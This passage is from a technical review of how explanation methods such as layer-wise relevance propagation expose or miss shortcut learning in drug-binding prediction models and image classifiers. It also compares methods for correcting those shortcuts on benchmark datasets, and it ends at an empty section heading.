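This is less of a problem than it sounds, because each network dealt with a single protein. When the protein is the same in every example, the right answer depends only on the ligand, so a network loses nothing by ignoring the protein. The ligand's position also carries some information about the pocket, since docking software placed it there. But position can't have mattered much, because a method that ignores it and labels each molecule like the most similar ones in the training data had an AUROC above 0.90 for 97 of the 102 targets.

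A better test is to train on some proteins and predict for others. Chen and colleagues trained networks on ten targets and tested them on the other 92. The average AUROC was 0.80, again whether or not the input included the protein. Ignoring the protein is a mistake in this test because a molecule that binds one protein may not bind another.

Chen and colleagues attribute the good scores to two biases. Analogue bias arises because ligands of the same protein, or of related proteins, are often similar. Decoy bias arises because the rules for choosing decoys leave a pattern that distinguishes decoys from actives of any kind. To separate the two biases, they replaced the decoys in the test with actives of other proteins, which lack that pattern. The table gives the average AUROC of networks trained on the ligands of one target, without the protein.

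| Tested on ligands of | Original decoys | Actives of other proteins as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| The same protein | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| A protein with a similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| A protein with a different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

With the new decoys, the networks did no better than guessing on proteins with a different function, as expected of networks that have no information about the protein. The 0.618 with the original decoys is therefore a sign of decoy bias. The bias was much stronger in some individual cases. For the enzyme COMT, networks trained on eleven unrelated proteins each had an AUROC above 0.9.

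Decoy bias is an artifact of how the collection was put together, and it is useless for finding drugs. Analogue bias is less clearly a flaw, because similar molecules often bind to the same protein, and chemists rely on this too. The bias becomes a problem when someone uses the model to look for a new type of drug, or believes that the model has learned the physics of binding.

### Predicting binding strength from similar molecules

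Models that predict binding strength mostly learn from PDBbind, a database of protein–ligand structures with measured binding strengths. Volkov, Turk and colleagues (2022), in *On the Frustration to Predict Binding Affinities from Protein-Ligand Structures*, found that a graph network given the interactions did no better than one given only the ligand or only the protein. *ToxBench* (2025) cites figures from 2022 in which the predictions of a network given only ligands had a correlation of 0.749 with the measured strengths, against 0.687 for a network given the interactions.

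Part of the reason is that the usual test set resembles the training data. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) compared every structure in PDBbind with the 285 structures of a common benchmark, CASF2016, and those of an older edition. For 49 per cent of the benchmark structures, they found close matches in the training data, with similar proteins, ligands, ligand positions and binding strengths.

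They then made predictions without any network, by averaging the binding strengths of the five training structures with the most similar ligands. The typical (root-mean-square) error on CASF2016 was 1.539 in pK, competitive with some published networks. After they removed close matches and repetitive examples from the training data, this method's error rose to 1.711. The error of Pafnucy, an established network, rose more, from 1.046 to 1.484.

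Graber and colleagues also trained their own graph network, GEMS, with and without the protein.

| Training data | Error with the protein | Error without the protein |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.223 | 1.424 |
| Cleaned | 1.308 | 1.572 |

They conclude that the network trained on cleaned data relies on a genuine understanding of protein–ligand interactions. The evidence for this is modest, because removing the protein increased the error by 0.26 with the cleaned data, only slightly more than the 0.20 with the original data. Cleaning did lower the error from 1.483 to 1.367 on the 144 benchmark structures that had no close match in the training data even before cleaning.

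A model can also use the protein as a shortcut. Some protein families have stronger known ligands than others, so a model can guess binding strength fairly well by recognising the family. *MIRAGE* (2026) measures this by comparing a random split of the data with one that tests on proteins from families absent from the training data. The figures are correlations between predicted and measured binding strengths.

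| Input | Random split | New protein families |
|---|---|---|
| Ligand only | 0.676 | 0.503 |
| Protein only | 0.653 | 0.330 |
| Both | 0.740 | 0.456 |

On the random split, predicting the average binding strength for the protein's family gave a correlation of 0.564. On new families, the model with both inputs did worse than the one with only the ligand, so what it had learned about proteins made its predictions worse. A drop in accuracy after removing the protein, as with GEMS, therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned how ligands and proteins interact. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HonestAffinity*, recommend that developers always test the effect of removing a component on both the usual split and one without such leaks.

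Some evidence also comes from EdgeSHAPer, a feature attribution method other than LRP. *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities* (Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath, 2023) used it to examine six graph neural networks. Each network received a graph in which points represent atoms and lines, called edges, join two ligand atoms, two protein atoms, or one of each. Edges between a ligand atom and a protein atom represent interactions. EdgeSHAPer estimates how much each edge changes the output on average when it is added to random selections of the other edges. The study used these estimates to identify the 25 most important edges for each prediction.

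For five of the networks, about 60 to 70 per cent of these edges were within the ligand and 21 to 28 per cent were interactions. The sixth, GC-GNN, had about 44 per cent of each. Its share of interactions also rose with binding strength, from 34 per cent for weak ligands to 52 per cent for strong ones. Even so, three of the other five networks had smaller average errors.

The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the makeup of each graph. If two thirds of a graph's edges are within the ligand, about two thirds of 25 edges picked at random would be too. The percentages also depend on the explanation method. The researchers repeated the analysis with GNNExplainer, which *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* describes as looking for a small part of the graph that preserves as much information about the prediction as possible. For one network, the share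 of interactions was 23 per cent with EdgeSHAPer and 41 per cent with GNNExplainer.

In the University of Bonn's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2023), Jürgen Bajorath explains that the networks mainly "remembered" similar molecules from training, which the release compares to Clever Hans. A large share of ligand edges is consistent with this explanation but can't establish it, because a network could instead have learned general rules about ligands. The success of simply looking up similar ligands is more direct evidence that memory would be enough. The networks' errors also suggest reliance on memory. They were between 0.5 and 0.9 for ligands of medium strength but about 1.5 to 1.7 for weak and strong ones, as happens when predictions stay too close to the average.

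### Comparing relevance with removing atoms

*Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring* (Hochuli, Helbling and colleagues, 2018) applied a variant of LRP to a network of the same general design as Chen's. The network's input is a cube 24 ångströms (2.4 nanometres) wide around the binding site, divided into cells half an ångström wide. For each cell, the network receives the density of each of 35 atom types. It predicts the binding strength and whether the ligand is in the right position.

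Most of the cube is empty, which causes trouble for LRP. Where there are no atoms, all the inputs are zero. A neuron in the first layer can still be active there because of its bias term, and it may receive relevance from above that it cannot pass on to any atom. Hochuli and colleagues take the relevance of all such neurons in a layer, $S$, and share it among the others:

$$R_j' = R_j + \frac{z_j}{\sum_k z_k}\, S .$$

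Suppose three neurons have totals of 3, 1 and 0 and relevances of 6, 2 and 2. The third neuron has nothing to pass its relevance to, so the first two receive 1.5 and 0.5 of it and end up with 7.5 and 2.5. The sum is still 10, but two units of relevance now appear on atoms even though they came from a neuron that responded to empty space.

To keep this information, the researchers also drew the redirected relevance at its original location. For a drug-like molecule bound to an HIV enzyme, the space just outside the binding site had negative relevance. They infer that the network would score a ligand higher if it filled this space, and note that some known inhibitors extend into it. Adding atoms there would be an easy way to test this, but they do not report trying it.

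They compared LRP with two other methods. The first, masking, removes atoms or small groups of atoms and measures the change in the output, so it is an intervention test for every part of the ligand. The second uses the gradient to find how the output would change if an atom moved slightly. For each structure, they calculated the correlation between the atoms' scores under different methods. In most comparisons, the correlations were centred around zero. Only LRP and the gradient agreed to some extent.

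So the atoms with high relevance were generally not the ones whose removal made a difference. In the small network with a horse and a watermark, the input with higher relevance was at least the one whose removal had the larger effect.

Masking is also an imperfect standard, because taking one carbon out of a ring leaves a molecule that cannot exist. Replacing an atom or group with another that fits would be a better test, as it is with words in a sentence. Still, someone improving a drug needs to know what a change would do, and these LRP heatmaps were a poor guide to that. Hochuli and colleagues consider masking the most understandable method. They acknowledge that LRP may have "limited usefulness in this domain", or may show relationships that people cannot yet interpret.

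One of their examples did suggest a weakness in the network. A flat ring in the ligand was stacked against a similar ring in the protein, which usually strengthens binding, but the gradient indicated that moving the ligand's ring away would improve the network's score. In the same structure, LRP highlighted a sugar in the middle of the ligand but neither the stacked rings nor the hydrogen bonds.

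Chen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote this study, later tested the network on DUD-E. Its average AUROC was 0.709, slightly below the 0.725 of AutoDock Vina, an older docking program that uses a hand-designed formula. In its original test, the network had clearly beaten Vina at recognising correct positions, but 60 per cent of the test structures were also in its training data.

### InteractionNet and hydrogen bonds

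In *Layer-wise relevance propagation of InteractionNet explains protein–ligand interactions at the atom level*, Cho, Lee and Choi (2020) cite Clever Hans decisions as a reason to examine their model, InteractionNet. The model predicts binding strength from a graph of the ligand and the protein atoms within 5 ångströms of it. They split 4,186 PDBbind structures at random into training, validation and test sets, so the close matches that Graber and colleagues found in PDBbind could also have inflated InteractionNet's accuracy.

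The input is a table $X$ with one row of features for each atom. After an initial layer that mixes each atom's features, the network updates the table in two steps:

$$X' = X + \mathrm{ReLU}(A_{\mathrm{C}} X W_{\mathrm{C}}), \qquad X'' = X' + \mathrm{ReLU}(A_{\mathrm{NC}} X' W_{\mathrm{NC}}) .$$

The matrix $A_{\mathrm{C}}$ has a 1 for every pair of atoms joined by a covalent bond, so each atom receives information from its neighbours in the same molecule. $A_{\mathrm{NC}}$ has a 1 for every pair of one ligand atom and one protein atom, so information can pass between the ligand and the protein. The network then adds up all the rows and feeds the result to ordinary layers that predict the binding strength.

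The three researchers used LRP-0 for the output layer, LRP-ε with ε = 0.25 for the other ordinary layers, and LRP-γ with γ = 100 for the two graph steps. They added up the relevance of each atom's features. A γ of 100 nearly eliminates negative contributions. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1, LRP-0 gives them 150 and −50 per cent of the relevance, while LRP-γ gives them 100.3 and −0.3 per cent. Atoms that weaken binding can therefore easily disappear from the heatmap.

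They compared the heatmaps of three ligands with the hydrogen bonds and hydrophobic contacts that standard geometric rules predict. They also rebuilt PotentialNet, an earlier network of similar accuracy, and computed heatmaps for it.

| Structure | Relevance in InteractionNet | Known interactions | PotentialNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1KAV, tyrosine phosphatase | Positive on one of two phosphate groups | Only that group is in the pocket, with six hydrogen bonds | Positive on both groups |
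| 3F7H, a protein that blocks cell death | Strongly positive on the amine at the end of the molecule | The amine has two hydrogen bonds | Negative on the amine |
| 4IVB, the kinase JAK1 | Positive on an alcohol oxygen and on all four nitrogens of a ring system | The oxygen has two hydrogen bonds, but only two of the nitrogens have any | Positive on the oxygen, not on the nitrogens |

Cho and colleagues conclude that InteractionNet detects actual hydrogen bonds and the surface where the molecules touch. The first structure is their best example because the ligand is symmetric, so a network that had only learned that phosphate groups bind strongly would mark both groups.

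But by the equations above, InteractionNet should have marked both as well. Every ligand atom is linked to every protein atom with the same weight, so every ligand atom receives the same sum from the protein. The network gets no information about which atoms are close together. In a symmetric molecule, matching atoms in the two halves would then have equal activations and relevance.

Something must have distinguished the two phosphate groups. According to the paper's description of the data, the links between protein and ligand relied heavily on distances, so the software may have used distances that the equations leave out. Or the two groups may have had different input features, such as a different charge, in which case the heatmap would give no information about the pocket. Turning the ligand around so that the other phosphate group is in the pocket, and checking whether the relevance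 moves, would show which explanation is right.

Another, simpler explanation for the JAK1 heatmap is that InteractionNet may have merely learned to rely on certain nitrogens and oxygens. Hydrogen bonds usually involve nitrogen or oxygen, so such a network would often seem to recognise the bonds. It would also mark all four nitrogens in the ring system, as InteractionNet did, rather than only the two that form bonds.

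InteractionNet's accuracy gives another reason for doubt. Its error was 1.379 without any links between protein and ligand and 1.321 with them. The improvement is statistically significant but small, with predictions typically off by a factor of about 21 instead of 24. Most of the network's predictive ability does not depend on any interaction between the two molecules. The three heatmaps, all from ligands whose binding strength the network predicted accurately, do not show this.

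LRP also assigns relevance to the protein atoms, so Cho and colleagues could have added up the protein's share over the whole test set, as Mastropietro and colleagues later did with edges. A very small share would have been a warning that the model made little use of the protein.

### Molecules written as text

Karpov, Godin and Tetko (2020), in *Transformer-CNN*, used a model that reads molecules as text, in the form of SMILES strings. In these strings, letters stand for atoms and other symbols for bonds, rings and charges. The same molecule has many valid strings, depending on the starting atom. The researchers first trained a transformer to convert any of these strings into a standard one, using almost 18 million pairs. They then kept the transformer's weights fixed and trained a convolutional network on its output to predict a property such as toxicity.

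They ran LRP from the prediction back only as far as the transformer's output, where each character still has its own position. The transformer's attention steps had already mixed information between characters, so relevance at an atom's position may partly come from other atoms. To reduce the influence of the notation, they wrote one string per atom, each starting from that atom, and averaged the results.

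Their toxicity model predicts the results of the Ames test, which shows whether a substance causes mutations in bacteria. It was trained on 6,542 compounds, of which 3,516 caused mutations, and reached an AUROC of 0.89. The best older methods, which rely on lists of chemical features, reached 0.86.

In one example from the paper, the model correctly predicted that 1-bromo-4-nitrobenzene causes mutations, with a score of 0.88. The molecule is a benzene ring with a bromine atom on one side and a nitro group (a nitrogen with two oxygens) on the other. LRP marked the nitro group and the ring with its bromine, and both are on published lists of warning signs for mutations.

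For one of the strings, 24.6 per cent of the relevance went to bias terms rather than to the characters. Karpov and colleagues suggest that an explanation becomes questionable if more than half of the relevance is lost this way. Reporting this loss is good practice, and few of the other LRP studies do so, but the 50 per cent limit is a rule of thumb. A heatmap that accounts for 75 per cent of the score can still be misleading if most of the missing quarter would have gone to one atom.

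SMILES writes one oxygen of the nitro group with a negative charge and the other with a double bond, and in this heatmap the charged one had more relevance. Karpov and colleagues explain that charged oxygens also occur in N-oxides, another group linked to mutations. But in the real molecule the two oxygens are equivalent, because they share the charge equally, so the difference in relevance seems to be an artifact of the notation. It may be harmless. One could check by writing the nitro group with two double bonds, as some databases do, and seeing whether the prediction changes.

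The other example is haloperidol, a drug for psychosis. A model trained on 1,311 compounds predicted that 14 milligrams would dissolve in a litre of water, which matches the measured value. According to LRP, the groups that contributed most to the predicted solubility were a hydroxyl group, a carbonyl group, a nitrogen and the halogens (one fluorine and one chlorine), while several carbons in the rings lowered it.

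Most of this is textbook chemistry, except the part about halogens. Karpov and colleagues write that all these groups can form ionisable zones that help water dissolve the substance, but fluorine and chlorine atoms attached to a carbon ring do not ionise in water and usually make a molecule less soluble. Adding one chlorine to benzene, for example, cuts its solubility by more than two thirds. Either the model had learned something wrong about halogens, or the relevance did not reflect what it had learned. Having the model predict the solubility of haloperidol without its chlorine would show which.

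Karpov and colleagues instead conclude that the explanation made sense and that the model was accurate because it used the right chemical features, not spurious correlations. Earlier in the paper, they say that if LRP gives a reasonable explanation, one can trust that the model relies on fundamental relationships between structure and properties. This reasoning can easily go wrong because researchers can usually think of a reason why an atom should matter, as they did here for an atom that should have made them suspicious.

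The lists of warning signs are not fully independent evidence either, because chemists derived many of them from results of the same test. If the tested compounds include few harmless nitro compounds, both the lists and the model could overestimate the danger. A stronger check would test whether the model recognises nitro compounds that do not cause mutations, and examine their heatmaps.

### Deep belief networks

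Some early deep learning models for drug targets were deep belief networks, and *Intelligent Health Care* lists drug development among the uses of this design. Developers first train each pair of layers in these networks to reproduce patterns in unlabelled data. They then add an output layer and adjust the weights with labelled examples, such as known drug-target pairs. *Survey on Deep Fuzzy Systems in regression applications* (Júnior, Mendes and colleagues, 2022) notes that the influence of the hidden units is difficult to investigate.

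After the second stage, the network is a classifier, so the usual LRP rules apply. They do not explain the generative model from the first stage, which describes how likely different patterns are and has no output score for binding to the target.

The neurons usually have a sigmoid activation, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which outputs 0.5 when its inputs are all zero, whereas ReLU outputs 0. As a result, LRP can give an input relevance with the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron has one input that contributes −1, no bias term, and a weight of 1 to the output. Its activation is $\sigma(-1) = 0.27$, so it starts with a relevance of 0.27. LRP-0 passes all of this to the input, because the input's share of the total contribution is −1/−1 = 1. The input therefore gets positive relevance even though it lowered the activation from 0.5 to 0.27. Users would need to check the signs with an intervention test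 before reading such a heatmap as evidence for or against binding.

Neha Ahlawat's work on cancer scans offers no example of a bias caught in a drug target model.

### Why expected chemistry is weak evidence

In all three LRP studies, the researchers checked whether the relevance made chemical sense for a few molecules. None of them used LRP to identify a shortcut and then confirmed it. Researchers found the biases in DUD-E and PDBbind by removing the protein, looking up similar molecules, or changing the decoys and the data split. These tests need few resources and measure the effect on a whole dataset.

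A model that relies on a shortcut can often still produce a sensible heatmap, so a sensible heatmap is not good evidence that the model has no shortcut. Suppose a network has memorised that molecules with a certain chemical group bind strongly to kinases. The group is probably common in known ligands because it forms hydrogen bonds with the protein, and chemists kept it for that reason. Relevance would then fall on exactly the atoms that make contact with the protein, even if the network used no information about the protein.

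Suppose that a sound model gives a sensible heatmap nine times out of ten, and a model that relies on a shortcut does so six times out of ten. If the two were considered equally likely beforehand, one sensible heatmap should raise confidence that the model is sound from 50 to only 60 per cent. The increase is smaller if the researchers chose the molecule because the prediction was accurate, or if they were generous about what counts as sensible.

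Some shortcuts would be nearly invisible in a heatmap of atoms. If a network had learned only that larger molecules bind more strongly, every atom would get a little positive relevance, and the heatmap would look like that of a molecule in which every atom contributes to binding.

Researchers still use known contacts to validate explanations. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* (Mahindran, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four gradient-based methods on graph networks. One of them, input times gradient, matches LRP-0 in simple ReLU networks. The methods agreed only modestly on which atoms were important, but up to 76 per cent of the atoms they agreed on were within 2 ångströms of the binding pocket in structures of kinases with their inhibitors.

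Mahindran and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods can find chemically meaningful features, and they may well be right. But their network processes the ligand and the protein separately, with no information about how one sits in the other, so it cannot determine which atoms touch the pocket. If important atoms match the contacts even in this network, a match in InteractionNet is weak evidence that it detects contacts.

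Computing each heatmap twice, once with the real protein and once with a different protein or a dummy atom, would be more informative. If the same atoms receive high relevance both times, the relevance reflects what the model has learned about the ligand alone, even if the heatmap matches the known hydrogen bonds. Chen and colleagues made this substitution for predictions in 2019, and doing the same for heatmaps would require no new data.

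## Whether correcting the reported shortcuts improves the models

None of the LRP studies in drug discovery corrected a model. Researchers have tried correcting image models, which lets them test a heatmap without relying on how plausible it looks. If the heatmap shows a real shortcut, removing the model's reliance on it should raise accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

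Researchers judge corrections by average group accuracy, because a model can do well on ordinary test accuracy by relying on a shortcut. They split the test set into four groups, by label and by shortcut, and average the four accuracies. Suppose 98 per cent of the smiling faces in a collection carry a bold watermark and 98 per cent of the unsmiling faces a faint one. A model that uses only the watermark is 98 per cent accurate on that collection, so a correction can hardly raise that figure. But its average group accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than guessing, because it gets everything right in the two common groups and everything wrong in the two rare ones.

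A gain on this measure still doesn't prove that the heatmap was right. Most corrections involve further training, which can help for unrelated reasons. Many also use group labels, which mark whether each example contains the suspected shortcut. If a person supplied those labels, the gain didn't come from the heatmap. The lack of a gain is equally hard to interpret, because the correction may have missed the shortcut or damaged useful features as well as the shortcut.

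### Removing a direction inside the network

Anders and colleagues introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which builds on the concept activation vector. This vector is the direction $v$ in one layer that separates examples with the artifact from examples without it. All the examples come from the same class, so that $v$ doesn't also capture differences between classes.

The projective version, P-ClArC, inserts a step after that layer:

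$$a' = a - v\,v^\top (a - z) .$$

Here $a$ is an example's activation vector, $v$ has length 1, and $z$ is the average activation vector of the examples without the artifact. The step sets the strength of the artifact's signal along $v$ to its average in those examples and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

The result depends on how accurate the estimated direction $v$ is. Suppose a layer has two activations, the first measuring a real sign of disease and the second a scanner mark. An image has $a = (4, 3)$, and the clean average is $z = (2, 1)$. With the correct direction, $v = (0, 1)$, the step gives $(4, 1)$, which removes the scanner mark and leaves the disease activation unchanged. With a poor estimate, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, it gives about $(2.3, 0.8)$, which also removes much of the disease activation.

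Anders and colleagues took $v$ from the weights of a linear classifier, which can be affected by the suppressor problem. In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, such weights favour the uninformative channel, even though the class averages differ by 3 in the informative channel and by 0 in the other. A newer method estimates $v$ from the covariance between the activations and the artifact labels, which for yes-or-no labels amounts to using the difference between the class averages. This method usually worked better in Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

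Two other versions retrain the network. A-ClArC adds the artifact to training examples of other classes, so that it stops predicting the label. RR-ClArC, a later variant, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \left( v^\top \nabla_a \left[ m^\top f(a) \right] \right)^2 .$$

The expression in round brackets measures how fast the scores $f(a)$ change as the artifact's signal grows. The weights $m$ determine which classes the penalty covers, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

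Anders and colleagues tested A-ClArC on the digits they had coloured themselves. All their networks were about 99 per cent accurate on ordinary test digits, but some fell to about 10 per cent when every test digit had the artifact's colour. After A-ClArC, the networks did almost as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

The results on ImageNet were more mixed. With the artifact pasted into every test photograph, A-ClArC clearly raised accuracy for the Chinese characters on cartons and brought accuracy for the jigsaw pattern back to about 50 per cent. It helped slightly with mannequin heads and made little difference to the other artifacts, most of which had barely affected the network. The comparison network had received the same amount of further training on unchanged photographs, so extra training does not explain the gains.

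The evidence for P-ClArC on ImageNet is weaker. Adding the mannequin-head direction had roughly halved the average output for the correct class, to 0.48, and P-ClArC raised it to 0.87. But the test added and removed the same vector $v$, and the projection cancels anything added along $v$, even if $v$ represents something other than mannequin heads. Heatmaps suggested that the vectors often represented the intended artifact, but not always. For example, all the stole photographs with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole. When Anders and colleagues corrected a late layer, the stole became less relevant and the corners became more relevant.

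### Penalising relevance in the background

Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, built LRP into training. Their network, ISNet, learns from images with a mask marking the foreground, such as the lungs in a chest X-ray. Tinauer and colleagues had used a similar idea on brain scans in 2022.

At each training step, software computes an LRP heatmap for every possible answer, using LRP-ε and the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule for pixels. It takes absolute values and divides them by the average inside the foreground. It then condenses the background into one number, $r$, giving the most weight to the pixels with the most relevance. With the usual settings, the penalty for a heatmap simplifies to

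$$-\ln\left(1 - \frac{r}{r+1}\right) = \ln(1 + r) .$$

The penalty is 0.69 when $r$ is 1 and about 0.10 when $r$ is 0.1. A plain average would dilute the relevance of a small watermark, as in the outside-inside relevance ratio, and the extra weight on the strongest pixels counteracts this. A second term keeps the total foreground relevance within a normal range, which prevents the heatmaps from vanishing or growing without limit. Once trained, the network needs neither masks nor heatmaps.

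Bassi and colleagues first added a shortcut to the images, a small triangle, circle or square in the background that corresponded to the label. They tested each network on images with the same shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes that corresponded to the wrong label. The figures are average F1 scores.

| Images | Network | Same shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breeds | Ordinary | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
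| Dog breeds | ISNet | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays | Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Chest X-rays | ISNet | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Faces | Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Faces | ISNet | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

ISNet's scores hardly changed with the planted shapes. On dogs and faces, they also matched those of ordinary networks trained without the shapes (0.56 and 0.80), so ignoring the background did not lower its scores there.

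The tests without planted shapes are closer to practice. Datasets for COVID-19 and tuberculosis often take X-rays of sick and healthy people from different hospitals, as in the data used to test PubMedCLIP. Bassi and colleagues trained on datasets like these and tested on X-rays from other sources. They also compared ISNet with a two-network system, where the first network isolates the lungs and the second classifies only that region.

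| Average F1 score | COVID-19, other sources | Tuberculosis, same sources | Tuberculosis, other source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.55 | above 0.98 | 0.57 |
| Lungs cut out first | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| ISNet | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

In detecting tuberculosis, ISNet did slightly worse than the ordinary network on data from the sources used in training, but much better on data from a new source. One would expect this result from removing a shortcut, and it is among the best evidence that an LRP-based correction can help on new data.

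But relying less on the background cannot easily explain all of ISNet's gain. Keeping only the lungs removes the background completely, yet it raised the F1 score by only 0.10 for COVID-19 and 0.01 for tuberculosis, compared with 0.23 and 0.17 for ISNet. Bassi and colleagues suggest that the second network in the pair may rely on the outline of the cut-out lungs, much as networks for skull-stripped scans seem to rely on the brain's edge. The penalty may also improve training in some way unrelated to the shortcut.

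ISNet uses masks to mark everything outside the lungs as suspect in advance, and it uses LRP heatmaps only to enforce this. Its success is therefore not evidence that LRP can discover a shortcut. ISNet would not penalize a shortcut inside the lungs, such as a difference in contrast between two X-ray machines.

### Adding edited images that a teacher relabels

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) works without heatmaps. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe it as a cycle:

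1. An image generator makes a small, realistic change to a training image that flips the model's answer. The result is called a counterfactual.
2. A teacher judges whether the change affected the feature that should decide the answer.
3. If it did not, the edited image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The model trains on the enlarged data, and the cycle can start again.

Suppose a model recognises smiles by the bold watermark. Given an unsmiling face, the generator may only make the watermark bolder, which changes the model's prediction to "smiling". The teacher still labels the face as unsmiling, so the picture enters the training data as an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, a combination that was rare before.

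CFKD needs no group labels and can work even if the rare groups are empty, but it does need a competent teacher. When Bender and colleagues replaced the teacher with random decisions, the model's accuracy fell to chance, so additional pictures alone do not explain the benefit. In most experiments the teacher was another network, trained on data without the shortcut. Someone with only biased data would not have such a network and would need an expert to judge the pictures. A human teacher worked almost as well when the researchers tried one on simple artificial images.

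CFKD also improved models in a test where the suspected shortcut was uncorrelated with the label. Bender and colleagues infer that it corrected other, unknown shortcuts. Whatever the cause, some of the improvement was unrelated to the suspected shortcut, so removing that shortcut may not explain all of CFKD's gains in other tests.

How well CFKD works depends heavily on the image generator. On tissue slides, it raised average group accuracy from 55.3 to 78.7 per cent with the generator its developers recommend, but accuracy stayed the same or fell with three other generators.

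### Five methods on five datasets

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD and two ClArC variants with two established methods that do not use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on a small set with the same number of examples from each group. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which the network does badly.

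| Dataset | What the model should use | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling | The facial expression | How bold a watermark is |
| Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of breast cancer in tissue | Colour tint that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Cell layers around an egg cell | Size of the follicle |

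The first four datasets each have two versions. In the symmetric version, 98 per cent of one class has one value of the shortcut and 98 per cent of the other class has the opposite value. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and the other is split 98 to 2. Each version has 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation, which is used to choose settings. A rare group therefore has eight training images and two validation images. The follicle dataset is a real collection of 1,507 images with its natural imbalance.

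For each dataset, all methods started from the same biased ResNet-18. The next table gives average group accuracy on test images, in per cent. Methods that need group labels used the true ones.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
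| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
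| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD was the most consistent method, with the best result on six of the nine datasets and the second best on two more. It was the only method to improve the Blond models substantially. On the asymmetric tissue slides, however, accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Delzer and Bender could not find out why, partly because judging edited tissue images requires a pathologist.

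Even the successful corrections left large errors. On the symmetric Smiling data, CFKD raised the worst group's accuracy from 7.3 to only 51.2 per cent.

The comparison favours CFKD and ClArC in some respects. DFR's developers recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but here DFR had to reuse training images. In most cases it used 32 images that the network already classified perfectly, so the network had little left to learn from them. Delzer and Bender also co-wrote the 2025 paper on CFKD. CFKD's scores for the symmetric datasets and the follicles are identical in the two papers, so the study does not independently confirm them.

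These results provide almost no evidence about LRP, because CFKD never uses it and ClArC, when given true group labels, computes its direction from those labels and the activations, without any heatmap. The table shows that developers can often reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut once someone can point out the shortcut or recognise the model's mistakes.

### Group labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters similar heatmaps, to test the whole process from heatmap to correction. SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets.

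| Dataset | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 86.8 | 76.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 90.4 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 54.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 68.8 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 76.1 |

On the Squares data, the labels were nearly perfect and both ClArC methods gave large gains. LRP can therefore help correct a model when the shortcut is as simple as a bright background. On the tissue slides, the gains were about one percentage point or less, and on the follicles, RR-ClArC made the model worse.

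SpRAy failed on both versions of the Blond data, on the symmetric tissue slides and on the asymmetric Smiling data. Even where it succeeded, its labels for rare groups could be poor. In the symmetric Smiling data, only six of the 30 unsmiling faces it placed in the bold-watermark group belonged there. SpRAy's best-known example involves a watermark, but every picture in this data had one, and only its boldness varied.

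Some of the failures occurred because SpRAy grouped images by other features. In the tissue slides, it grouped them by a black bar that happened to occur in only one class, and it often grouped the Blond images by background colour. These may be real shortcuts that the experiment created by accident, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this with.

The successes also depended on people who already knew the shortcut. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the researchers drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps after trying many settings. They doubt that someone who did not know the shortcut could have reproduced their groups. Clear heatmaps did not reliably give good groups, and some unclear ones worked very well on the Squares data.

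### Choosing a model with two examples per group

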